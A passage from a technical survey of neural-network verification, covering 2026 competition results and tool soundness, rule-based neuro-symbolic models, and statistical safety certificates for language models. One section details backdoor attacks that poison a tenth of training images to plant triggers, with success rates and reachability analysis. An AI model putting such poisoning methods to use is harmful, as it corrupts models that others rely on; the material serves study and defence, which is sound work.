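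The shares also depend on which queries the proposers kept. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. For ViT, they also removed images on which a strong gradient attack succeeded. The tools would probably settle a larger share of unfiltered test images.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, helps show which benchmarks are still hard. It runs a standard gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation, and never splits a query into cases. It settled 46% of the regular queries. On CORA it settled 147 queries, compared with 152 for the best tools, and on a malware benchmark it settled 149 of 150. On CIFAR-100 it proved nothing, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the images its method handles well.

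### Large networks with easy questions

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it. However, some of those queries allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel changes, most units deep in the network vary too little to switch between active and inactive, so the verifier has little to approximate.

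The two vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about 2,000 times fewer. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 queries about them. In these queries, all 3,072 input values may change at once, by up to 1/255 each. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The proposers had already simplified these networks to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

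The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of a query's difficulty. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. Five tools settled all of its queries.

### Networks trained to be verified

In certified training, developers train a network so that its bounds stay tight over each perturbation set, which can make proofs easier. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that the class cannot change within ε.

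| Dataset | ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 |

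On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard network lost 26 percentage points of accuracy and almost half of its certified accuracy when the guaranteed radius rose from 2/255 to 8/255. A developer who wants a guarantee against larger changes currently has to accept many more errors on unaltered images.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing without a result. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but more of its queries timed out. If longer runs proved robustness in all the undecided cases for both networks, the wide one would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

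Kaulen chose ten queries per network for the competition benchmark, deliberately favouring slow ones. Of the 60 queries chosen, 18 had timed out in the original runs. α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of the full set of queries but only 63% of this selection, where the time limit averaged six minutes per query.

### Wrong verdicts

Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong result in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues count both false verdicts and missing counterexamples as wrong results, so the totals cover more than unsound proofs. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes its poor showing partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none.

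Penalties for 86 of NeuralSAT's wrong results, all on safeNLP, cancelled the points it earned there for 963 correct ones. Without those 86 errors, it would have narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place. But the score for a benchmark cannot fall below zero, so once a tool has lost all its points there, further errors don't lower its score.

The scoring can also reward guesses. A tool gains on average by answering "proved" without a proof if the chance that a competitor refutes it is below 1 in 16. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If it finds no violation, it can report the property as proved. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs. On the cGAN benchmark it received credit for nine, one more than any other tool.

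ACT's result on the vision transformers is also doubtful. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed images with known adversarial examples. A program that always answered "proved" would get full marks unless a competitor found a new counterexample.

Elsewhere, ACT was much weaker. It proved 35 queries on CIFAR-100, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the sheared digits, it gave wrong results for seven of the eight queries that have counterexamples. ACT compares sample runs of a network with its computed bounds, which can expose some errors. But no tool refuted any of its 200 verdicts, so the competition counted them all as correct.

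*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case from two years earlier, in which the α,β-CROWN team discovered unsound behaviour in Marabou on the same transformer benchmark. Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample existed where the researchers expected one.

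In 2026, the organisers credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one of 50 queries about an adaptive cruise control system. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which together cover all 50 queries, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The rules allow such contradictory verdicts if the counterexample is valid only within a small numerical tolerance.

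### Queries with known answers

Ordinary queries are a weak test of the code that produces proofs. In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples using only a standard gradient attack, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182. A verifier that starts with such an attack stops once the attack succeeds, without trying to prove the property, so those queries would not reveal a bug in its proof code.

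SoundnessBench avoids this problem by planting counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 2026 version, which has 60 queries on two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 other queries and got the last one wrong. Vibecheck found 39, proved 14 and left 7 undecided. The penalty for the wrong answer put α,β-CROWN behind vibecheck. NeuralSAT settled 27 queries correctly and 8 wrongly, and SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples.

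Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark by encoding 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct verdict is known even if no verifier can find it. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 queries correctly. CORA was right on 99 and wrong on one. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong results were on this benchmark. NNV and n2v found all 50 solutions but did not prove any of the other 50 formulas unsolvable.

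Scoring does not yet use known answers, though Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore this. For now, a tool that gives a false proof for a SoundnessBench query loses points only if another tool finds the hidden counterexample. A longer-term goal is to require a checkable certificate with each proof, which would also make it possible to check proofs for queries whose answers nobody knows.

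### A verifier written by a coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came second in both tracks. In the regular track it scored 2,279 out of 2,400, compared with 2,344 for α,β-CROWN, and it had or tied for the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks.

The two researchers also entered nnenum, an older verifier that Bak's group has developed for years, and it came eleventh. Vibecheck combines methods that earlier tools used, including bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and the adjustable lower line for ReLU. Its developers describe only its fast branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

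The result shows that a coding agent can turn published methods into a competitive verifier very quickly, but not that someone without Bak's experience could have done the same. Bak is an expert in the field, helps organise the competition, and proposed or co-proposed three of the benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks also date from earlier years, so a developer could test new code against published results.

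The evidence that vibecheck is sound comes from the competition, where it had no wrong results in the regular track, even on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. The organisers could check its 1,161 counterexamples, but its 1,947 proofs count as correct only because no competitor refuted them. Agreement with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent tool would be, because vibecheck borrows some of α,β-CROWN's methods and the two could share a mistake. The developers' entry in the competition report lists vibecheck's methods but no soundness tests or proof certificates.

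Long experience with a tool does not guarantee that it is sound. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition for several years, gave one wrong verdict, and nnenum gave 58. A certificate checker would work the same way for human-written and AI-written verifiers, because it checks each proof rather than the program that found it.

### Changes since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists seven ranked tools, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2024, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. The 2026 competition had almost twice as many tools. Vibecheck, a new entrant, came second, PyRAT stayed third and NeuralSAT dropped to fourth.

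The scoring stayed the same, but the mix of benchmarks changed, so a higher overall share of settled queries would not by itself show that the tools had improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

The specification format also changed. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precisely defined syntax and no standard parser to read specification files, so each team wrote its own. These parsers accepted slightly different files, and one that misread a specification could lead a verifier to prove the wrong property. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, strict data types and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

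The old format also forced people to put parts of the specification into the network. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to check physical limits, so its proposers added layers to compute them. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output depends on the input, so the network also outputs a copy of its input. Version 2.0 can express nonlinear conditions directly.

Every regular benchmark came in both versions of the format in 2026, and most tools could read the new one. Four of the six extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. At most five tools settled any queries in each of those four, and in one of them only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck did. The organisers plan to use only the new format next year.

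### Who chooses the questions

At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks came from members of teams that had also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. This is partly because few other people know how to write verification queries. Competitors often do well on one another's benchmarks, but developers tend to propose networks that verifiers can at least read, and participants decide by vote which benchmarks count towards the main ranking.

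Teams may also adjust their tools for each benchmark. NNV's developers say they did so, while NeuralSAT's say their tool needs no tuning. Someone with a new network won't have a tool already tuned for it. Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to show what a non-expert could achieve with simple methods and modest hardware. Its 46% may be a better guide for that user than the winner's 94%, though neither figure comes from a random sample of real networks.

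Some specifications have no practical meaning. In the benchmark of networks with two inputs, the verifier must check for each query whether the output stays above or below a randomly generated number. For VGG-16, the proposer chose the pixels at random. These specifications can still be used to measure a verifier's speed and accuracy, but proving that one holds gives a user no reason to trust the network.

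Other benchmarks are closer to engineering practice. In one, the aerospace company Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the benchmark's queries test whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving that 45 properties hold and finding counterexamples to the other 17. These totals do not show whether any of the 17 violations would matter to a maintenance crew. An engineer would have to judge whether the sensor readings in the counterexamples could occur.

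Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the field has so far focused on efficient algorithms and tools, with less support for the people who write specifications. The competition's scoring reflects the same priority, since it awards points for settling a query but doesn't reward choosing a useful one.

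## Experiments on models that reason with explicit rules

Most networks in the competition compute an answer directly from the input, while a rule-based model derives it from concepts. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* notes that people often consider such models robust by design because the rules exclude nonsensical answers. Researchers have tested this belief by extending verifiers to cover the rules and attacking pairs of models that differ only in whether they use rules.

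### How DeepProbLog computes an answer

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, added networks to a programming language for probabilistic logic. In a common test of such models, the program receives two images of handwritten digits and must return their sum. The network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the rules of addition do the rest. The probability of an answer y is

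P(y) = the sum of p(z) over all combinations of concepts z from which the rules derive y.

Suppose the first image is a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 2 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 2 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2. The digits add up to 5 if they are (3, 2), which has probability 0.72, or (2, 3), which has probability 0.02, so P(5) = 0.74.

This calculation uses only addition and multiplication, so training can trace an error in the sum back to the network's weights. The training data needs correct sums but not labels for the individual digits.

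The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so a driving model with 21 of them has more than two million. DeepProbLog therefore first compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that avoids repeating work. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) points out that compiling large formulas can itself take too much computation. Some researchers instead use partial circuits, which cover only some of the combinations and so give a lower bound on the probability.

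### Carrying bounds through the rules

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) attach the compiled circuit to the end of the network. An existing verifier can then bound the combined calculation, from the pixels to the final probability.

Their main example has two rules for a car. It must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate, never both. One network estimates the probabilities of "red light" and "car in front" from a camera image. Another gives probabilities for "brake" and "accelerate", which add up to 1. The probability that the rules hold is

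P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front).

With brake = 0.7, accelerate = 0.3, red light = 0.6 and car in front = 0.8, P is 0.724. If small changes to the image can move each value by up to 0.1 in either direction, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606 and an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.86. The lower bound is above 0.5, so the model counts as robust for this image. The bounds are slightly too wide because they allow "brake" and "accelerate" to both be low or both be high. The two must add up to 1, so P actually lies between 0.612 and 0.83.

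Computing the exact range is much harder in general. If one probability changes and the others stay fixed, P changes linearly, so its extremes occur where every probability is at one end of its range. That leaves up to 2ⁿ cases for n concepts, and without a compiled circuit, each case can require a sum over exponentially many combinations. The published version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, proves that a yes-or-no version of this problem is NP^PP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that involves guessing a solution and then solving a difficult counting problem to check it. Compiling the rules in advance makes each case fast to check, but searching through the cases remains hard.

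### How far the method scales

Manginas and colleagues tested sums of two to six digits with a network that recognises 98% of single digits. They compared two methods that both use interval arithmetic for the network. One also uses it for the rules, while the other calculates exact bounds through the rules with an optimisation program. The table shows the share of sums proved robust when each pixel may change by up to 0.001.

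| Digits in the sum | Exact bounds through the rules | Interval arithmetic throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The less computationally demanding method loses very little here, and it runs on a single processor thread. The exact method could use up to 1,024 threads, but with a limit of 0.01 per pixel it did not finish any sum of five or six digits in 72 hours. Marabou could not process the whole model because it did not support some of the operations. For the digit network alone, it needed an average of 314 seconds per image.

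The rules of addition do not seem to make the model more robust. A sum is stable when all its digits are, and misreading one digit usually changes it. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of being provably stable, the chance that all digits were stable would be 90.6%, 86.3%, 82.1% and 78.2% for sums of two to five digits. The exact method's results are almost the same.

The researchers also applied the braking rules to 3,143 dashcam video frames, using about a fifth of them for testing. They had selected frames in which the real car obeyed the rules. The verifier took about 0.09 seconds per frame and proved 96.8% of the test frames robust at ε = 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest of these changes is about a quarter of one brightness step. The interval bounds may be too loose to prove more, so the low figures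 do not necessarily mean that the model fails this easily. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to allow proofs for larger changes.

The proved property is also weaker than "the car stops at red lights", because the rules only compare the two networks' outputs. Suppose the light is red, but the first network gives "red light" a probability of 0.02 and "car in front" 0.01, while the second gives "accelerate" 0.98. Then P is about 0.97, so the rules appear to hold even though the car drives through the red light.

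### Poisoned training data

Those proofs concern changes to an image after training. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* examines backdoors, which an attacker plants through the training data and activates with a trigger in the image.

The researchers built matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same image-processing network, data and training settings. One passed the network's output to DeepProbLog as concepts, and the other used an ordinary output layer to choose the answer directly. There were four tasks:

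- Addition and multiplication: the model sees one handwritten digit and receives a second number from 0 to 9 as plain data.
- Clothing: the model identifies an item in a picture and also receives the name of a second item. The two must suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body.
- Driving: the model recognises 21 concepts in a traffic scene and derives a combination of four actions, such as "forward" and "stop".

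The attacker could alter a tenth of the training images and their final answers, but could not alter the rules, the training procedure, or the second number or item. The researchers tried four published attacks and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They counted a success only if the model answered correctly without the trigger and gave the attacker's chosen answer with it. One attack failed on both arithmetic tasks even when the model used no rules, so the table covers the other three.

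| Task and attacker's answer | Reachability | Success with rules | Success without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 9 | 10.5% | 9.8–9.9% | 86.3–99.8% |
| Addition, 13 | 10.5% | 8.2–10.1% | 84.0–99.9% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 91.3–99.9% | 92.7–99.9% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 0% | 59.9–89.4% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 10.2% | 6.7–10.0% | 80.3–89.6% |
| Clothing, bag | 81.2% | 80.2–81.6% | 98.9–99.9% |
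| Clothing, ankle boot | 56.6% | 55.3–56.7% | 97.7–99.9% |
| Driving, forward | 100% | 58.5–97.3% | 51.2–97.9% |
| Driving, forward and stop | 0% | 0% | 42.2–99.7% |

On addition, the rules reduced the attack's success rate from at least 84% to at most 10.1% for every target answer tested. On multiplication, their effect depended entirely on the target answer.

### Why some answers are out of reach

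The network in the rule-based model sees only the image, so a trigger can make it report a false concept but cannot change the final answer directly. The rules combine that concept with information the attacker does not control, which the paper calls the context. Reachability is the largest share of contexts in which a single false concept gives the attacker's answer:

R(y) = the maximum, over all concepts z, of the probability that z and a random context give y.

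In addition, suppose the attacker wants the answer 9 and the trigger makes the network read every digit as a 5. The answer is 9 only when the second number is 4, which happens about one time in ten. Any other false digit also works with just one second number, so reachability is about 10%. (The exact figure varies slightly because the test cases do not contain all numbers equally often.)

For multiplication, a false 0 makes the product 0 whatever the second digit is, so a product of 0 has 100% reachability. No two digits multiply to 13, so its reachability is zero. A product of 24 requires 3 × 8 or 4 × 6, so each of these false digits works with only one second digit.

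In the clothing task, the rules accept a bag with anything except another bag. Bags were the second item in about 18% of the test cases, so reachability is about 82%. The driving model has no context, because it derives every concept from the image. Its reachability is therefore 100% if any combination of concepts produces the answer the attacker wants, and zero otherwise.

A developer can calculate reachability before training the model, without knowing which attack to expect. However, reachability is an upper bound on an attack's success rate only if the trigger always produces the same concept. An attacker who knew the context and could choose among several triggers might exceed that bound.

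The driving results also show that the rules may block the attacks that are least useful to an attacker. "Forward and stop" is a contradiction that a simple check on the final output could catch. The rules did not consistently protect against attacks aimed at producing "forward", which could be dangerous at a red light.

### When any wrong answer will do

Where the table shows a low success rate, the other answers may still be wrong. For the multiplication target 24, *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* reports that the attack succeeded in 13.7% of cases when the second number was 3, 33.1% when it was 4, 36.7% when it was 6 and 14.4% when it was 8. To get 24, the network must have read the image as an 8, 6, 4 or 3 respectively. These rates add up to about 98%, but only about four in ten test images show one of those digits. The network therefore misread more than half of the images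 with the trigger, even though the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time overall.

The researchers also tested attacks that count any wrong answer as a success. During training, the attacker replaced each correct answer with the next one in the list. For the same three attacks, the success rates were:

| Task | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 83–93% | 56–98% |
| Multiplication | 1–52% | 80–91% |
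| Clothing | 74–78% | 98–100% |
| Driving | 43–96% | 44–95% |

Rules gave no overall protection in addition or driving. To raise every sum by one, the network only has to read the first digit as one higher, whatever the second number is. This doesn't work in multiplication, where reading 5 as 6 turns 5 × 7 = 35 into 42, not 36. The false answers in the training data therefore mostly contradict the rules, and the better result for multiplication may depend on how the attacker chose them.

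In the rule-based models, images with the trigger formed a separate group in the network's internal representation even when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data. The rules then determined which false answers could result. The study covers only DeepProbLog and single-image tasks, and does not test attackers who can change concept labels, which the researchers consider a stronger threat.

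### Right answers from wrong concepts

A rule-based model can also learn false concepts without an attacker. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Teso and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept recogniser that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

Suppose every training example for addition pairs an even digit with an odd one. A network could classify each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. It would turn 2 + 3 into 3 + 2 and 8 + 1 into 9 + 0, and every training sum would be correct. But it would turn 2 + 2 into 3 + 3 and output 6. Adding pairs of equal digits to the training data would rule out this shortcut.

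More training data does not always help a model learn the correct concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a driving model that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that systematically confuses pedestrians with red lights still gives the correct action every time, even if the training data contains every combination of the two. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that, in general, correct answers alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts.

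A robustness proof about a network's final answer does not reveal whether the network has mistaken one concept for another. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, a verifier may still prove that the answer stays "stop" for every small change to the image. Suppose a developer then reuses the network in an ambulance, with rules that allow it to pass red lights but not to hit pedestrians. The ambulance would not stop for the pedestrian, even though the original proof would still be valid for the original rules.

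A verifier can check concepts directly, for example by testing whether the probability of "pedestrian" stays above 0.5 for all images close to a photograph of a pedestrian. This is an ordinary robustness query on the network, but someone has to label the concepts in the test photographs. Training on answers alone requires no concept labels, which is one reason shortcuts can go unnoticed.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the rules themselves. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries, such as two concepts that can swap places without changing any answer. It proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to check once found, but no known method can always rule out all shortcuts quickly. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025)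 proposes changing the model instead, using prototypes that encourage the network to base each concept on the right evidence.

### When rules can correct a mistake

Rules have the best chance of improving robustness when several concepts carry overlapping information, because an incorrect prediction of one concept then conflicts with the others. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used this idea in an early system with certified robustness, described in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. The system has separate networks, called sensors, that each recognise one thing, and weighted rules combine their outputs.

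In their simplest example, one sensor detects cats, another detects animals, and a rule says that every cat is an animal. Suppose an attack on a picture without any animal raises "cat" to 0.9 but leaves "animal" at 0.05. If the rule is absolute, it removes the combination "cat but not animal". The remaining combinations have these weights:

- cat and animal: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- animal but not cat: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005
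- neither: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

The probability of "cat" falls to 0.045/0.145, or about 31%, and the attack fails. Because of the rule, the attacker must also raise the probability of "animal" to bring "cat" back over 50%, but in this case the threshold is fairly low, at about 0.11.

Yang and colleagues tested the approach on photographs of 18 kinds of primate, with 25 sensors for the individual kinds and for groups such as apes and monkeys. At one limit on the size of the attacker's change, they certified 78.9% of predictions as correct when the attacker targeted a tenth of the sensors, compared with 23.4% for a model without rules. When the attacker targeted half the sensors, they certified 35.9%, compared with 22.7% for the model without rules.

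These results assume that the attacker cannot affect the remaining sensors. That would be reasonable for separate cameras, but here all the sensors take the same photograph as input, so altering it could affect them all.

A second experiment dropped this assumption. The sensors extracted share prices from news articles, and the rules required the old price, the new price and the reported change to agree. When the researchers lowered the confidence of every sensor's top answer by 0.5, the system with rules kept a certified accuracy of 100%, compared with 94.7% without rules. With a reduction of 0.9, certified accuracy was 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without. However, the researchers changed the confidence values directly instead of altering the articles, and built the test set from examples that satisfied the rules.

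Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, examine models that learn the relationship between concepts and classes from data. They prove that an attack on the concept recogniser cannot change the probabilities of the final classes by more than it changes those of the concept combinations. The reasoning step therefore does not make an attack worse, but it may not weaken it. Small effects can also add up across concepts, so if an attack shifts the probabilities of five concepts by 0.1 each, the bound allows a shift of up to 0.5 in the class probabilities.

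They then change the reasoning step so that it can correct errors. Suppose a no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash, and every other sign differs from it in all three ways. An attack makes the network assign "blue" a probability of 0.9, while "round" and "slash" stay at 0.95. The combination "red, round, slash" now has a probability of 0.09. But "blue, round, slash" has a probability of 0.81 and is closer to the no-entry sign than to any other, so the new reasoning step counts it towards that sign too. The total is 0.90, and the model still recognises the sign.

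If any two classes differ in at least d concepts, this method can correct up to (d − 1)/2 false concepts, rounded down. It can correct none in ordinary addition, where changing one digit gives another valid sum, so Chen and Zhao restricted their data to combinations that differ in more concepts. On sums of five digits with d = 5, an attack on one digit with ε = 0.11 reduced accuracy to below 40% with the usual reasoning step, but accuracy stayed above 80% with the new one. These results cover only particular attacks and are not certified guarantees. The attacks aimed to change the concepts, and an attack aimed directly at the final answer might do more damage.

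On traffic signs, the new version performed about as well as the usual reasoning step. Both resisted weak attacks better than two other kinds of concept-based model, but this advantage shrank as the attacks grew stronger. All the diamond-shaped signs in that dataset were white, so the network may have used shape to recognise colour. An attack on one concept then disturbed several others, more than the method could correct. Training the network on attacked images reduced this effect and made the model more robust.

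## Sampling, filters and rule checks for language models

The models in these experiments are small classifiers. Language models have billions of weights, far too many for exact verifiers to handle. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Lumos* that outsiders have no access to the weights of leading commercial models. Researchers therefore settle for narrower results. They prove properties of a small filter in front of the model, estimate failure rates from samples, add up the probabilities of the most likely responses, or check individual answers against written rules.

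### Proofs about a small filter

The safeNLP benchmark from the 2026 verification competition consists of two small text classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other classifies medical queries.

A verifier works on numbers, so a separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a vector called its embedding. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's proposers built each query:

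1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. They generated rewordings by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
3. They represented each rewording as a list of 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box around these points, from the lowest to the highest value of each number.

The verifier then checks whether the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, so α,β-CROWN could settle all 1,080 queries within 20 seconds each. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT or the chatbot behind the filter.

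### Points without sentences, and sentences outside the box

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three rewordings lay at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The smallest box containing them runs from 1 to 3 in both directions, so it also contains (1, 3), which may not be the embedding of any sentence. If the classifier is wrong there, the verifier returns a counterexample that nobody can turn back into text. If a user phrases the question in a way that nobody generated, and the embedding of that wording is (3.5, 2), it lies outside the box and the proof does not cover it.

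In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences. They report that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding lies in the box, a proof guarantees that the filter misclassifies the sentence.

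Smaller regions make proofs easier but contain fewer new rewordings. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes drawn around rewordings allowed more proofs and contained more new rewordings than fixed-size cubes around single sentences. Part of the gain came from the boxes' size and part from their shape. They also rotated the boxes to fit the points more closely. In the two-number example, a rotated box can be a thin strip along the diagonal, which excludes (1, 3). Training the classifier on attacks within these regions allowed more proofs without reducing how many new rewordings the regions covered.

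### Failure rates from random samples

A tester can also treat the language model as a black box and measure how often it fails. In the usual procedure for a statistical certificate, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe, the tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it, scores each response as acceptable or not, and computes a confidence interval for the failure rate.

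Suppose 300 samples produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It drops to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which many of these certificates use, divides the 5% between its two ends and gives an upper limit of 1.2%. A limit of one in a million would take about three million samples without a failure.

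The limit holds only for the distribution that produced the prompts, and an attacker need not sample from it. Suppose a model fails on exactly one of 10,000 equally likely prompts. Its failure rate is 0.01%, and 300 random prompts will miss the bad one 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can make the model fail every time. Evidence of bad behaviour is more robust to attackers, because if a model fails on at least 90% of random prompts, an attacker can make it fail at least that often by sampling from the same distribution.

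The interval also does not account for scoring errors. If an automatic judge flags only half of all harmful responses, an upper limit of 1% on flagged responses means an upper limit of 2% on harmful ones.

### Prompts built from graphs

Lumos, by Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for defining prompt distributions. It represents possible scenarios as a graph and builds each prompt from a random part of that graph. For example, each node can be a question that invites a harmful answer, and edges can connect questions of similar meaning. A random path that never repeats a node then gives a conversation that stays on one subject. The certificate bounds the probability that the model gives a harmful response at any point in such a conversation.

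The language can also express earlier certificates for fairness, reading comprehension and how AI agents choose tools. For instance, a comprehension test can take its questions from a graph of medical facts.

For driving scenes, Lumos passes text descriptions to external tools that produce images. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on right turns in rainy weather. They found with high confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe. Another model, Llava, advised a vehicle to drive ahead despite a nearby road barrier. The 10% bound applies to the distribution of images the tools produce, which may differ from what a car's camera records.

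Certificates for single responses become weak when a tester combines them over a long conversation. If each response is safe with probability at least 0.99, multiplying gives a lower bound of 0.82 on the probability that all responses are safe over 20 turns, and 0.37 over 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens these bounds by grouping similar conversation states and tracking how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In its experiments on six language models, the observed safety was higher than the certified bounds.

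### Rare failures and calibrated thresholds

Estimating how often a very rare failure occurs takes too many ordinary samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a modified model that produces harmful responses more often. To correct for the change, it weights each harmful response x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the modified one.

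Suppose the only harmful response has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the modified one. Among 100 samples from the modified model, it appears about ten times, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 10 × 0.001/100 = 0.0001, which is correct. But if there were another kind of harmful response that the modified model almost never produced, the estimate would usually be too low. The experiments cover only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

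Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold for a system that can decline to answer. Suppose the system answers only when its confidence is above the threshold. With n labelled examples and a target error rate α, conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold for which

(number of wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on those examples. If the next question comes from the same source, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of examples. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so if it answers only a tenth of all questions, up to half of its answers could be wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines the method's limits for structured outputs.

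### Adding up the likeliest responses

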